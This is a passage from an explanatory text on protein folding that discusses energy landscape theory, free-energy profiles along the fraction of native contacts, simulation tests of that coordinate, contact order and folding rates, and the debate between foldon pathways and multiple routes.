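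If the chain loses entropy early, F rises to −45 at the halfway point. The chain is then about 150 times (e⁵) less likely to be half folded than to be fully folded or fully unfolded, and it has two distinct populations, as small proteins do in experiments.

The barrier is a small difference between large numbers. As the chain moves to Q = 0.5, it loses 23 units of entropy and 7 of the ruggedness term, while its energy falls by 25, which leaves a barrier of 5. A 10% error in the energy alone would change the barrier by half, so barrier heights are much harder to calculate than the overall slope.

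### Why entropy and energy fail to cancel

Plotkin and Onuchic explain the mismatch by comparing folding with the growth of a crystal from a small nucleus. Native contacts tend to cluster, because a residue is stabilized most when its neighbours are also in place. Residues on the surface of a small native core have fewer contacts than those inside, which raises the energy. The rest of the chain forms loops that have to leave the core and re-enter it in several places, which restricts them even before they fold. Both effects are largest, relative to the stabilization the chain has gained, partway through folding.

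Cooperative contacts have a similar effect. Three oily residues packed together bury more surface than the sum of the pairs, so part of the drop in energy comes only when several contacts have formed. Suppose that each contact in the example lowers the energy only if a partner has also formed, so that the average energy is −50Q². The energy at the halfway point is then only −12.5, and the barrier is 12.5Tf even though the entropy still falls in a straight line. In the extreme case, the energy doesn't fall until every contact has formed. The landscape is then Levinthal's golf course, and without ruggedness its barrier is T times the entire entropy.

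Barnase, a bacterial enzyme of about 110 residues, is stable by about 20 kT at room temperature, or 0.18 kT per residue. Plotkin and Onuchic calculate that if its residues folded independently, each would be native 55% of the time. A typical molecule would then have about 60 native residues, and folding would take about a billion years. Folding in a millisecond would require about eight times the measured stability.

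In the chain of independent residues described earlier, the energy falls steadily toward the native state as more residues become native. But there are many ways to choose which half of the residues are native, so the entropy S bulges above the straight line. F therefore has a single minimum in the middle, where a two-state protein has a barrier, and the chain does not have two distinct states.

### Diffusion along Q

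Q goes up and down in small steps as contacts form and break. If the chain passes through many conformations with similar Q before Q changes much, Q moves like a particle diffusing on the curve F(Q). The probability P of each value of Q then changes with time according to

∂P/∂t = ∂/∂Q { D(Q) [∂P/∂Q + P ∂(F/T)/∂Q] }.

The first term in the square brackets spreads the population out, and the second moves it towards lower free energy. The diffusion coefficient D(Q) sets the speed of both. The average folding time follows from a double integral over the profile:

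τ = ∫ dQ ∫ dQ′ e^([F(Q) − F(Q′)]/T) / D(Q).

The outer integral runs from the unfolded to the folded value of Q, and the inner one from 0 to Q. If there is a clear barrier of height ΔF, the places that matter are the bottom of the unfolded valley and the top of the barrier. The integral then reduces to a formula of the kind that Hendrik Kramers derived in 1940 for chemical reactions. When the curve bends equally sharply in both places,

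τ ≈ 2π τ_corr e^(ΔF/T),

where τ_corr is the time over which an unfolded chain's value of Q loses its memory of earlier values.

Ruggedness slows this motion. A chain at temperature T typically sits ΔE²/T below the average energy of its group, and Bryngelson and colleagues assume that it must climb back to about the average before it can rearrange. The Boltzmann factor for this climb gives

D ≈ D₀ e^(−(ΔE/T)²),

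where D₀ is the diffusion coefficient on a smooth landscape. Robert Zwanzig derived the same expression for diffusion over a rough surface, and researchers who study glasses call it the Ferry law. It applies at temperatures above about 2Tg, and closer to Tg the exponent grows more slowly.

The formula exaggerates the slowdown in a real chain. With ΔE² = 28, D is about 10¹² times smaller than D₀, so a movement that takes a nanosecond on a smooth landscape would take more than 20 minutes. Plotkin and Onuchic average over the possible exits from a trap, some of which are lower than average, and this halves the exponent. The same movement then takes about a millisecond, close to what experimenters measure in molten globules. (The agreement is not independent evidence, because estimates of ΔE come from measurements of this kind.)

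Similar conformations also have similar energies, so a chain can escape from a trap by rearranging only part of itself. Plotkin and Onuchic estimate that this lowers the barriers between traps at Tg to about a third of their height. For a collapsed chain with an entropy of 50, the search time drops from around 100,000 years to milliseconds. They acknowledge that a chain might therefore fold on a landscape with almost no slope if its traps are shallow enough. They still favour the funnel because proteins keep their structure through many mutations and changes of conditions, whereas on a landscape without a slope, a small change could give a completely different structure the lowest energy.

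### The lattice test

In *Diffusive Dynamics of the Reaction Coordinate for Protein Folding Funnels* (1996), Socci, Onuchic and Wolynes tested whether F(Q) and a diffusion coefficient are enough to predict folding times. They simulated the same 27-bead chain, with three kinds of bead, that served earlier as a model of a small helical protein. Its folding temperature is 1.51 and its glass temperature is about 1. At the folding temperature, F(Q) has one valley near 7 native contacts and another at all 28.

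They first calculated F(Q) from long equilibrium simulations. To find D, they followed the number of native contacts while the chain remained unfolded, and divided the size of its fluctuations by their correlation time. They then put F(Q) and D into the diffusion formulas. Separately, they released chains from random unfolded conformations at a range of temperatures and counted the steps each took to reach the native state.

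The double integral and the shorter Kramers-type formula both predicted the fastest folding time to well within a factor of two. They also reproduced the slower folding at higher and lower temperatures. At the folding temperature, the chain took about 3.3 million steps on average to fold, but in a sample run the final passage over the barrier took only about 100,000 steps. The chain spends nearly all its time wandering in the unfolded valley, long enough that its starting point no longer affects when it folds, so folding happens at a constant rate.

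Because F(Q) and D came from simulations of the same chain, the test shows only that the two quantities are enough to predict the folding time, not that anyone could calculate them from a sequence. Socci and colleagues also had to inspect individual runs to locate the barrier, which lay between 16 and 22 contacts. The curve was often highest at 25 contacts, but a single move could take the chain straight from 23 to 28.

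The simulations give weaker support to the formula for D. Fitting it to the measured diffusion coefficients gives a ΔE² of about 8, and the version for temperatures nearer the glass temperature Tg gives 15. Socci and colleagues directly measured values of 22 just above Tg and 51 at the folding temperature. They attribute the difference to the partial rearrangements described above. An ordinary activation law with a single fixed barrier fits the diffusion data equally well.

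### What the reduction requires

One coordinate is enough only if the energy correlates with Q, conformations of equal Q interconvert quickly, and the temperature is above Tg.

If energy and Q were uncorrelated, the chain would face Levinthal's random search, and a chain with Q near zero could be either moving freely or stuck in a deep trap. Atomic simulations suggest that energy and Q are correlated in real proteins. In *Examining a Thermodynamic Order Parameter of Protein Folding*, Chong and Ham (2018) analysed a simulation of about 400 microseconds of a 35-residue piece of the protein villin and found a correlation of magnitude 0.86 between Q and the energy.

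If conformations of equal Q interconvert slowly, how a chain folds depends on details that Q leaves out. In the hairpin described earlier, a chain with the four contacts nearest its turn has the same Q as a chain with the four contacts at its loose ends. If the two forms rarely interconvert, they fold at different rates, and the population no longer follows a single exponential. The description then needs a second coordinate to tell them apart.

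According to Socci and colleagues, other properties, such as compactness or the amount of helix, don't need their own coordinates if they stay constant or follow Q closely. Their lattice chain collapses much faster than it folds, so its compactness doesn't need a separate coordinate. They expect large proteins to need several coordinates, because different parts of the chain can fold separately, each with its own funnel. This can happen well above the glass temperature.

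Below the glass temperature (Tg), F(Q) still describes an average over many sequences, but a particular chain's behaviour depends on the exact energies of its few traps. Bryngelson and colleagues explain the difference with brass. All pieces with the same proportions of copper and zinc have nearly the same density, although their atoms are arranged differently. Similarly, the details of a sequence have little effect on its folding rate above Tg, but below Tg a single mutation can change the rate drastically.

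The glass temperature also depends on Q, because entropy and ruggedness both change as the chain folds. In the example with early entropy loss, it rises from 0.62Tf at Q = 0 to 0.73Tf at the barrier and 0.84Tf at Q = 0.75. At a suitable temperature, a chain could therefore cross the barrier before becoming glassy. Bryngelson and colleagues expect such a chain to fold with a single dominant rate and distinct intermediates late in folding. If the chain becomes glassy before reaching the barrier, folding has several rates and the one-dimensional description fails.

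The ratio of folding temperature to glass temperature (Tf/Tg) in real proteins is uncertain. When Plotkin and Onuchic allow for similar conformations having similar energies, their estimate drops to between 1.1 and 1.4, depending on the entropy. They think 1.1 is probably too low because the calculation makes the landscape too smooth.

### Funnels, pathways and downhill folding

A pathway is a definite series of intermediate structures. A funnel requires only that energy fall on average towards the native state, so different molecules may form their contacts in different orders. A preferred order is still possible, and Bryngelson and colleagues expect a few distinct pathways to appear once a chain becomes glassy.

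A protein's funneled landscape has many local minima, and a chain often has to break contacts and rise in energy before it can get closer to the native state. The funnel is therefore not a convex surface, which curves upwards everywhere like a bowl and has no separate valleys to trap the chain.

A protein with an energy funnel can still have a free-energy barrier to folding, as the example shows. Folding without such a barrier is called downhill folding. F(Q) then has a single valley, near the native state, and the folding time depends mainly on D. Bryngelson and colleagues expect downhill folding when conditions strongly favour the native state, but rarely near the folding temperature.

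Cooling alone may not remove the barrier. In the example, cooling to 0.85Tf lowers the barrier from 5Tf to about 2.8Tf, if the energies don't change. Just below that temperature, the conformations at Q = 0.75 become glassy, so this chain can't fold both downhill and freely at any temperature.

Downhill folding is hard to recognise in experiments. Almost any S-shaped melting curve fits a two-state model, and folding can follow a single exponential even without a barrier. A better test is to measure melting with several methods. If there are only two states, every method measures the same two populations and gives the same melting temperature.

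In 2002 Victor Muñoz and co-workers reported that the melting temperature of BBL, a 40-residue piece of a bacterial enzyme, depended on the method used to measure it. They concluded that BBL folds downhill under all conditions. Alan Fersht's group disputed this and reported a barrier to folding. A later simulation found that the barrier disappears in acid, so the two groups' results may not conflict. BBL is therefore weak evidence that any protein folds downhill under all conditions.

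### Karplus's objection to the drawings

In the usual drawing of a funnel, height stands for energy and width for the number of conformations. Karplus (2011), in *Behind the folding funnel diagram*, objected to the drawing's suggestion that the narrowing walls guide the chain to the bottom. He argued that free energy has the primary role in folding and that the loss of entropy near the native state hinders folding.

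The example supports him, because between Q = 0 and Q = 0.5 the average energy falls by 25Tf while the free energy rises by 5Tf. Anyone who read the height of the funnel as the free energy of a folding stage would wrongly conclude that all proteins fold downhill.

Karplus (1997) had already accepted, in *The Levinthal paradox*, that a bias towards the native state over much of the energy surface may govern folding, and that a chain can reach the native state in many ways.

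Energy landscape theorists had defined their terms well before 2011. Bryngelson and colleagues use "energy" to mean the free energy of one complete conformation of the chain, averaged over the surrounding water. Plotkin and Onuchic define the funnel's depth as this same energy and its width as the entropy of the chain. *Solution of Levinthal's Paradox and a Physical Theory of Protein Folding Times* describes it as normal to include the entropy of the water in the "energy".

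These definitions answer the charge that the theory itself confuses the two quantities, because F(Q) includes the loss of entropy, which raises it. A reader who sees only the drawing could still confuse them, because the height of the funnel is the free energy of a single conformation and F(Q) is the free energy of a whole group. The loose wording has also persisted despite the criticism. Chong and Ham write of a "funneled free energy landscape", although the quantity that falls with Q in their simulation is the energy of individual conformations. Plotting E(Q), TS(Q) and F(Q) as separate curves avoids the problem.

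## How well the fraction of native contacts describes folding

A free-energy profile F(Q) along the fraction of native contacts, Q, can look convincing even if Q poorly predicts what a chain will do next. Suppose half the chains at the top of the barrier were certain to fold and the other half were certain to unfold. F(Q) would still give the correct populations, but knowing Q for one of these chains would be almost no help in predicting whether it would fold.

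The folding probability of a conformation, P_fold, is the probability that a chain starting from it reaches the folded state before the unfolded state. It is estimated by running many simulations from that conformation, each with different random thermal motion, and counting the share that reach the folded state first. In a two-state protein, conformations with a P_fold of 0.5 make up the transition state.

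### Comparing Q with the folding probability

In 2006 three energy landscape theorists compared Q with P_fold for two small two-state proteins, the src SH3 domain and chymotrypsin inhibitor 2. For each protein they picked 2,400 conformations with Q between 0.3 and 0.8 and ran 100 simulations from each conformation. At the peak of F(Q), the average P_fold was about 0.5 for both proteins.

An average P_fold of 0.5 could still come from a mixture of conformations with very different chances of folding. Some conformations near the peak did have a P_fold below 0.4 or above 0.6, though sampling error alone would put about one in twenty outside that range. A statistical comparison found no structural difference between the transition-state conformations identified using Q and those identified using P_fold.

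The theorists also calculated Φ-values, which indicate how far each residue's native contacts have formed in the transition state. Experimenters infer these values from the effects of mutations. The Φ-values calculated using Q and P_fold had a correlation of about 0.90 for the SH3 domain and 0.95 for the inhibitor. For the SH3 domain, the correlation with measured values was 0.65 using Q and 0.70 using P_fold, so most of the disagreement with experiment came from the simulated model and very little from the choice of Q. The chain's overall size was a much worse coordinate.

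These simulations used a Gō model, in which only native contacts attract, so the landscape is a funnel by construction. The comparison therefore shows that Q works when the main assumption of energy landscape theory holds, but not whether it works in a protein whose non-native contacts also attract.

More complicated proteins needed more than one coordinate even in a Gō model. A designed protein with three repeating units had a broad barrier, from Q = 0.3 to 0.7, because it could start folding from either end. Separate values of Q for its two halves distinguished the two routes. Cyanovirin-N folded through an intermediate, and most of its conformations with a P_fold of 0.5 belonged to that intermediate rather than to either transition state. The theorists concluded that P_fold itself fails for such proteins.

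That conclusion applies mainly to the use of 0.5 as a cut-off. If the two barriers are equally high, a chain at the top of the first falls back to the unfolded state half the time. Otherwise it enters the intermediate, from which it has an even chance of folding, so its P_fold is 0.25. At the top of the second barrier, P_fold is 0.75. A profile along the full range of P_fold would therefore still show both barriers. Krivov, in *Protein Folding Free Energy Landscape along the Committor*, describes P_fold, also called the committor, as the optimal folding coordinate. Q is easier to calculate because it requires only a single conformation, whereas P_fold requires many simulations.

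### Q in simulations of every atom

Best, Hummer and Eaton (2013), in *Native contacts determine protein folding mechanisms in atomistic simulations*, tested Q on simulations by David Shaw's group in which any pair of residues can attract. The simulations include every atom of the protein and the surrounding water, use the same general energy function for every protein, and run long enough for the chains to fold and unfold repeatedly. The test covered nine proteins of roughly 20 to 80 residues, with folding times from microseconds to milliseconds.

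Best and colleagues looked at transition paths, the brief stretches in which a chain crosses directly between the unfolded and folded states. For each value of Q they calculated the probability that a chain with that value is on a transition path (TP):

P(TP|Q) = P(Q|TP) × P(TP) / P(Q).

Here P(Q|TP) is how often a given value of Q occurs on transition paths, P(TP) is the fraction of time the chain spends on them, and P(Q) is how often that value occurs overall.

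For a chain that moves by diffusion, the probability of being on a transition path cannot exceed one half. Let p be the folding probability of a conformation. At equilibrium the motion looks the same forwards and backwards in time, so p is also the probability that the chain was in the folded state more recently than in the unfolded state. The chain is on a transition path if it came from one state and is heading for the other. The probability of this is 2p(1 − p), which has a maximum of 0.5 at p = 0.5.

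This test detects mixtures that can be missed if we only average P_fold. If half the chains at some value of Q have P_fold = 0.1 and the other half have P_fold = 0.9, the average is 0.5, but P(TP|Q) is only 0.18.

In the simulation of NuG2, a redesigned form of protein G, P(TP|Q) peaked at about 0.45, at Q = 0.67. If the average folding probability there is one half, its standard deviation is about 0.16, so chains at the barrier have similar but not identical chances of folding. A Gō model of protein G had an only slightly higher peak of 0.46.

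All nine proteins had a sharp peak near one half. A few estimates exceeded the theoretical maximum, but those came from simulations with few transition paths and had large uncertainties.

This result is a little less general than it sounds, because Best and colleagues included only proteins that had a free-energy barrier along Q. A protein whose barrier didn't show up along Q would have been left out. They also note that Q is often a poor coordinate for lattice chains. They suspect, without having checked, that a lattice chain's restricted moves can leave it many steps from the native state even when Q is high.

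### Native and non-native contacts

Q counts only native contacts, but its success does not prove that non-native contacts are irrelevant, because a particular one could still guide every chain over the barrier. To look for such contacts, Best and colleagues compared how long each contact lasts on transition paths and in the unfolded state. They counted a contact as formed once two heavy atoms came within 3.5 ångströms, and as broken once the nearest atoms were more than 8 ångströms apart. The gap between the two distances keeps thermal jitter from being counted as repeated breaking.

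Native contacts tended to last longer on transition paths than in the unfolded state. For non-native contacts, the ratio of the two lifetimes scattered evenly around 1. Random stretches of trajectory from the unfolded state gave a similar scatter, so most of the scatter was statistical noise.

A few non-native contacts lasted longer on transition paths, but nearly all were close neighbours of native ones. In the hairpin used earlier, for example, closing the native contact between residues 8 and 17 also brings residues 9 and 17 close together. The Gō model of protein G showed the same effect even though its non-native pairs only repel each other, so geometry is enough to explain it.

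Best and colleagues also asked how strongly each contact predicts that a chain outside the folded state is on a transition path. Native contacts again provided nearly all the information, though some were more informative than others. One hairpin in NuG2 is already present in much of the unfolded population, so its presence is only weak evidence that the chain is about to fold, but Q weights its contacts the same as any others.

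The exception was α3D, a designed protein made of three helices. Its helices often packed together out of register during folding, probably because the sequence of each helix has a repeating pattern that fits in more than one position. Best and colleagues suggest that its designers selected for a stable structure but not against competing ones. But NuG2, also designed, behaved like the natural proteins, and the λ-repressor, a natural protein made of helices, showed a pattern similar to that of α3D, so the cause may have as much to do with helices as with design.

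The analysis covers only the barrier crossing. Non-native contacts could still slow folding by trapping chains before they reach the barrier, which Best and colleagues say their method cannot measure.

### Different structures with the same Q

Lammert, Noel and Onuchic (2012), in *The Dominant Folding Route Minimizes Backbone Distortion in SH3*, give an example of what Q leaves out. Their Gō-type model of the SH3 domain has 57 residues and 140 native contacts. They added a second coordinate that compares the number of contacts in the protein's central sheet with the number in the sheets at its two ends.

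Chains usually cross the barrier with the central sheet mostly formed and the ends still loose. A chain with the reverse pattern can have the same fraction of native contacts, Q, but its free energy is higher. The model gives every native contact the same strength, so the difference comes from strain. In the reverse pattern, the backbone bends awkwardly and holds contacts away from their ideal distances by less than 0.2 ångströms on average. Q is adequate for this protein because chains rarely adopt the reverse pattern.

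A profile along Q may also miss an intermediate. Elcock (2006), in *Molecular Simulations of Cotranslational Protein Folding*, simulated barnase with a similar model and found no sign of an intermediate in the profile at any temperature, although an earlier study with a Gō model had found one. The two models were not identical, so the discrepancy may come from the models rather than from the use of Q.

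### Memory

The diffusion equation for Q assumes that folding is Markovian, meaning that the chain's next move depends only on its current value of Q and not on how it got there. This assumption can fail when different structures have the same Q. If some chains at Q = 0.4 are stuck in a trap while others move freely, a chain that has been at 0.4 for a long time is more likely to be stuck than one that has just arrived. The chain's past then helps to predict its future, and a model that uses only the current Q will get some of the timing wrong.

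Fakhoury, Sosso and Habershon (2026), in *A Simulation-Free Topological Basis for Building Compact Koopman Models of Protein Folding*, call these errors severe, citing earlier work. Their own results show what Q misses in GTT, a 35-residue WW domain that is one of the nine proteins Best and colleagues studied.

They built a Koopman model, a linear rule that predicts how the averages of many measured quantities change over a fixed interval, in this case 100 nanoseconds. The measured quantities were 1,216 functions of how closely a conformation resembles 608 reference contact maps. (A contact map is a table of which residues are touching.) The model breaks the motion into modes, each of which fades exponentially at its own rate. If a share λ of a mode survives one interval τ, its relaxation time is

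t = −τ / ln λ.

The table lists the three slowest modes. Its last column follows from the relaxation times.

| Relaxation time (microseconds) | What the mode distinguishes | Share left after 1 microsecond |
|---|---|---|
| 10.6 | Folded chains from unfolded ones | 91% |
| 0.6 | Chains in a misfolded trap from all others | 19% |
| 0.2 | Chains that form different pairs of strands first | 0.7% |

The fraction of native contacts, Q, follows the slowest mode well, but it cannot be used to identify the trap or distinguish between the folding routes. In the trap, the chain's turns are one residue out of place, and the chain has to unfold before it can fold correctly.

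The number of variables needed for a good description therefore depends on how finely one wants to follow the chain in time. Over ten microseconds, the two faster modes die away and one variable is nearly enough. Over half a microsecond, it helps to know whether the chain is trapped, and over shorter times the route matters too. Fakhoury and colleagues keep three modes in their main model of this protein, but use five when they divide its conformations into 232 small states, which they then merge into three large ones (folded, unfolded and trapped). They do not give a number that works for every protein.

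Even here, Q estimates the overall folding time well. When Fakhoury and colleagues used Q to define the folded and unfolded states, they found average folding times of 18 microseconds for the WW domain and 22 microseconds for the protein NTL9. The original analysis of the same simulations gave 21 ± 6 and 29 ± 7 microseconds.

The trap is compatible with the finding that non-native contacts play no part in how this WW domain folds. A chain enters the trap from the unfolded state and must return there before it can fold, so transition paths don't pass through it. Best and colleagues also excluded neighbours of native contacts from their analysis, which would leave out contacts displaced by a residue or two.

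An alternative to adding variables is to include the chain's memory in the friction, as Plotkin and Wolynes (1997) do in *Non-Markovian Configurational Diffusion and Reaction Coordinates for Protein Folding*. Fast and slow motions then meet different resistance. Without memory, their theory reduces to the usual Kramers-type calculation.

Not all the studies that Fakhoury and colleagues cite count against Q, either. In *Coordinate-dependent diffusion in protein folding*, Best and Hummer call diffusion on a low-dimensional free-energy surface "remarkably successful" for small proteins. They found that the diffusion coefficient hardly depends on Q, so a single value can be used for the whole free-energy profile. For coordinates that directly measure the chain's movements in space, the coefficient falls steeply during folding.

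### Contact order and folding rates

Q describes how far a single protein has folded. The native structure also helps to explain why some proteins fold faster than others. Plaxco, Simons and colleagues (2000) report in *Topology, Stability, Sequence, and Length* that the fastest simple single-domain proteins fold a million times faster than the slowest.

Plaxco, Simons and Baker (1998), in *Contact Order, Transition State Placement and the Refolding Rates of Single Domain Proteins*, related these rates to contact order, the average distance along the chain between residues that touch in the native state, divided by the length of the chain. For a chain of L residues with N native contacts,

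contact order = (sum of |i − j| over the native contacts) / (L × N).

The ten contacts of the 24-residue hairpin join residues 5 to 23 places apart, 14 on average, so its contact order is 14/24, or 0.58. A helix of the same length whose contacts all join residues four places apart has a contact order of 0.17. Proteins with a low contact order tend to fold faster. One plausible reason is that joining residues far apart along the chain closes a long loop, which reduces the chain's entropy more than closing a short one.

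Contact order correlates strongly with the logarithm of the folding rate. *Why do protein folding rates correlate with metrics of native topology* describes the discovery as serendipitous. A pattern found by luck in a small set of proteins could easily be a coincidence, but this one held up well for two-state proteins, and the correlation generally improved as more data came in. In 2002, Makarov, Keller and colleagues wrote in *How the folding rate constant of simple, single-domain proteins depends* that contact order alone accounts for the rates of two dozen structurally unrelated proteins, a dependence they considered unique in chemical kinetics.

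Single mutations can change a protein's folding rate significantly without changing its contact order, and some proteins with similar contact orders fold at different rates. Extending the predictions to proteins that fold through intermediates required a different measure, absolute contact order, which is not divided by chain length. It predicts rates fairly accurately for these proteins as well as for two-state folders and short peptides.

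A more detailed physical model, which calculates folding from the native structure, gave a correlation of 0.69 with the measured rates of 37 single-domain proteins, accounting for about half of the variation. The native structure therefore carries a lot of information about folding rates, but the particular sequence still matters.

### The native structure as an input

Both Q and contact order require the native contact map. In the SH3 model, the 57 residues form 1,431 pairs that are more than three places apart in the chain, and 140 of these pairs touch in the native structure. Listing which 140 takes about 650 bits, or yes-or-no choices, though a more efficient code would need fewer because real proteins use only some of the possible patterns. Once the map is known, recording the number of native contacts at any moment takes only about 7 bits. Because the map has to be supplied only once,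 this greatly shortens the description of a long trajectory.

The sequence takes only about 250 bits to specify, and Anfinsen's experiments suggest that it determines the native structure. In principle, then, the map follows from the sequence and the laws of physics, but deriving it is difficult.

A Gō model starts from the native structure, so it can explain how a chain reaches that structure but not why the sequence has that structure and not another. The simulations by Shaw's group are better evidence for a funnel, because nobody put the native contacts into their energy function. They show that small proteins can reach their native states under general physical rules, though this took enormous computation.

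AlphaFold, a large neural network that uses alignments of related protein sequences, can predict the native contact map of a protein that nobody has studied experimentally, so Q can be defined for that protein too. But a complete account that starts from the sequence would then have to include AlphaFold's learned weights as well as Q. A shorter rule for predicting the map may still exist, since training only had to find a rule that works, not the shortest one.

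An order parameter can be defined without the native structure. Chong and Ham, who found the correlation of 0.86 between Q and energy in villin, also analyzed a simulation of a WW domain that starts unfolded and folds after about 9 microseconds, treating its native structure as unknown. The chain's energy gave a clear sign of folding, but its distance from its average shape did not. The funnel can therefore be used to identify the native state without specifying it in advance. This requires a detailed energy calculation for each conformation, and the simulation has to reach the native state first.

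Of the three meanings of "simple" distinguished at the start, the tests of Q support the claim that a few variables can predict the dynamics. The support is strongest for small proteins with a known native structure, and stronger for the overall course of folding than for its short-lived detours. The tests do not support a short rule from sequence to structure, or a short description of every atom's motion. A description with few variables can also still be long. Each of the three slow modes of the WW domain is a weighted combination of 1,216 functions, whereas Q needs only a list of native contacts and a count.

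## Many routes or one ordered pathway

The fraction of native contacts, Q, measures folding progress on a continuous scale. *The nature of protein folding pathways* (Englander and Mayne, 2014) instead describes folding as a short series of steps. In this account, a protein consists of foldons, groups of about 20 to 30 residues that fold and unfold as units, and these form in a fixed order because each finished foldon stabilises the next.

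Both sides of the dispute have used the word "foldon". According to *Take home lessons from studies of related proteins*, Wolynes and co-workers adopted it early on for a stretch of chain that folds independently. Englander later widened it to include any set of residues that fold cooperatively, even if they lie far apart along the chain.

The fixed order is the stronger part of the claim. A protein with five foldons that always form in the same order passes through four intermediates. If the foldons could form in any order, there would be 30 possible intermediates and 120 routes.

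### What hydrogen exchange measures

Nearly every residue has a hydrogen atom on its backbone nitrogen. In an unfolded chain, this hydrogen readily exchanges with hydrogens from the surrounding water. A hydrogen bond inside a folded structure prevents the exchange, so researchers can measure exchange to find which parts of the chain have folded.

In a pulse-labelling experiment, researchers start with an unfolded protein that carries deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen, at these positions. They dilute it into ordinary water to start folding. After a chosen time, they raise the pH for a few milliseconds to make exchange very fast. Exposed positions pick up ordinary hydrogen, and protected ones keep their deuterium. The researchers then lower the pH to stop the exchange, cut the protein into fragments and weigh them. A fragment that had folded before the pulse is heavier than the same fragment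 from a molecule where it was still unfolded, so the two populations give separate peaks.

The first results for cytochrome c, a protein of 104 residues, seemed to favour several routes. After 12 milliseconds, the helices at the two ends of the chain had joined in about half the molecules, and they joined later in the rest. Englander and Mayne attribute this difference to clumping at high concentrations and a pulse that lasted 50 milliseconds. The intermediate unfolds about 12 times a second, so about 45% of the molecules would unfold at least once during such a pulse and lose deuterium despite having folded. A 10-millisecond pulse cuts this to about 11%. With the shorter pulse and a much lower concentration, the end helices joined in a single early step in all the molecules.

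The most detailed order of folding comes from ribonuclease H, an enzyme of 155 residues. One helix and one strand fold first, followed by a neighbouring helix and strand, then another helical region, and finally the ends of the chain. Englander and Mayne estimate that fewer than 5% of molecules take any other route. In *Tracing a protein's folding pathway over evolutionary time*, Lim, Bolin and Marqusee found a similar intermediate in related enzymes and in reconstructed ancestors separated by billions of years, so the intermediate is not peculiar to one amino acid sequence. A funnel could also explain why it persists, since proteins with the same native structure tend to have similar transition states.

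A second kind of exchange experiment uses protein that has already folded. Partly open forms of cytochrome c make up between one in a thousand and one in a billion of the molecules. Exchange can detect these rare forms because a buried hydrogen can exchange only when its part of the chain opens. To find out whether the foldons open independently, Englander's group changed the stability of particular foldons and measured the effect on the others. Each successive form had one more foldon open than the last. At equilibrium, each unfolding step happens as often as its reverse, so the reverse order is a folding pathway. The end helices open last, which agrees with the pulse experiments, where they form first.

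### Why folding in units might help

Englander and Mayne argue that foldons solve Levinthal's problem because a random search has to find only the first small unit. With three shapes per residue and a picosecond per attempt, searching two 20-residue segments separately takes about 7 milliseconds. This assumes that each segment can find its shape alone and keep it. If both have to be right at the same moment, the search takes about 140 days. Foldons greatly shorten the search, but the chain still needs an energy bias within each foldon.

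They also doubt that single residues can supply the bias of about 2 kT that fast folding requires, since a residue on its own has little chance of finding its native partners. A foldon that docks onto structure that has already formed benefits from many interactions at once. Plotkin and Onuchic's calculation for barnase also requires contacts to reinforce one another, so both accounts depend on cooperativity.

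### Would many routes mean many traps?

The disagreement became explicit in 2017. Englander and Mayne (2017) restated their position in *The case for defined protein folding pathways*, and a commentary in the same journal was titled *Clash between energy landscape theory and foldon-dependent protein folding*. William Eaton and Peter Wolynes replied in a letter titled *Theory, simulations, and experiments show that proteins fold by multiple pathways*.

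Whether that conclusion contradicts the foldon account depends on what counts as a different pathway. *Dissecting Multiple Pathways in the Relaxation Dynamics*, a study of helix formation, points out that no two simulated trajectories are identical atom by atom. Englander and Mayne can accept this, because they expect a disordered search within each foldon. The study also cites simulations in which small proteins take several routes even when one ignores fine detail. Those simulations conflict with a single ordered pathway, at least for the proteins they cover.

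Bustamante and colleagues call the controversy unresolved in their 2025 perspective, but they give an argument against many routes:

1. On a funnel, folding can start anywhere along the chain and follow a huge number of routes.
2. A chain can lower its free energy without gaining native contacts.
3. Some stable intermediates therefore have few native contacts, and a chain that enters one is trapped.
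4. With so many routes available, many or most of them lead to traps.
5. A chain would then be very unlikely to reach its native state.

Since proteins reach their native states, the argument counts against the funnel. Landscape theorists can grant the second and third steps, which describe a random chain well. They reject the fourth, because minimal frustration is the claim that natural sequences have few deep traps. The number of routes doesn't determine the number of traps. For example, the good and bad folders on the lattice had the same possible conformations and moves but very different traps.

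The first step also overstates the theory. Some routes close long loops early and others strain the backbone, as in the SH3 model, so most molecules can fold along a few routes even without traps.

A protein that folds along a single pathway can still get trapped. In cytochrome c, part of the chain can bind to the iron-containing heme group in the wrong place. This blocks the next foldon from forming, and molecules accumulate at that point. *Folding of a LysM Domain* argues that on a funnel, by contrast, a chain can get around an obstacle by another route.

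Given this answer, the argument doesn't refute the funnel, but that doesn't establish that proteins use many routes. A protein with little frustration could still fold in one order. Englander and Mayne discuss a simulation by Weinkam and co-workers of a simplified cytochrome c, whose energy fell as native pairs approached each other. The model also included a cooperativity term and a strong influence from the heme. Foldons emerged and assembled in steps similar to those seen in experiments. Weinkam and co-workers emphasised the heme, while Englander and Mayne credit the cooperativity term. Under either explanation, a protein can have a funneled landscape and still fold along an ordered pathway.

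### Separate routes or errors on one route

Some molecules may fold more slowly than others because they follow a different route, or because something delays them on the same route. Krishna and Englander (2007), in *A unified mechanism for protein folding*, favour the second explanation, which they call a predetermined pathway with optional errors.

One part of the enzyme tryptophan synthase is a good example for the single-pathway side. Its folding kinetics suggested four parallel routes. But the bond before the amino acid proline can take two forms that interconvert slowly, which delays folding in molecules with the wrong form. Researchers eliminated the extra routes one at a time by replacing prolines or adding an enzyme that speeds up the interconversion.

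Bhatia and Udgaonkar (2024), in *Understanding the heterogeneity intrinsic to protein folding*, report that monellin, a small sweet-tasting protein, still folds by competing routes after the relevant prolines are replaced. Fluorescent labels at several pairs of positions revealed four structurally distinct populations early in folding, and the same structural change was fast on one route and slow on another. Averaged over all the molecules, however, the structure formed in a clear order that agreed with hydrogen exchange experiments. An orderly average is therefore weak evidence that every molecule follows the same order.

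Bhatia and Udgaonkar also question the best examples of a single pathway. In cytochrome c, ribonuclease H and the larger maltose-binding protein, structure forms in several exponential phases even after corrections for known errors. They concede that these proteins may still fold mainly by one route, and that experiments have not found more than a few routes for any protein. Englander's own group reported an exception to a strict order in *Branching in the sequential folding pathway of cytochrome c* (Krishna, Maity and colleagues, 2007). Englander and Mayne explain that either of two foldons can form first at the branch.

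The experiments support a dominant order of folding steps in some proteins and a few routes in others. Neither result resembles the countless equal paths that a funnel drawing may suggest, but the claim that every protein has only one route also seems too strong.

### Circular permutants

Researchers make a circular permutant by joining the two ends of a protein and cutting the chain somewhere else. The new protein has almost the same contacts in its native state, but the residues in contact are separated by different distances along the chain. Many permutants still fold to the original structure.

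Joining residue 1 of the 24-residue hairpin to residue 24 and cutting the turn between residues 12 and 13 changes how far apart residues are along the chain. Residues 3 and 22 go from 19 places apart to 5, while residues 10 and 15 go from 5 to 19. The original chain would probably start folding near its turn, where the loops are shortest, and the permutant would probably start near the old ends.

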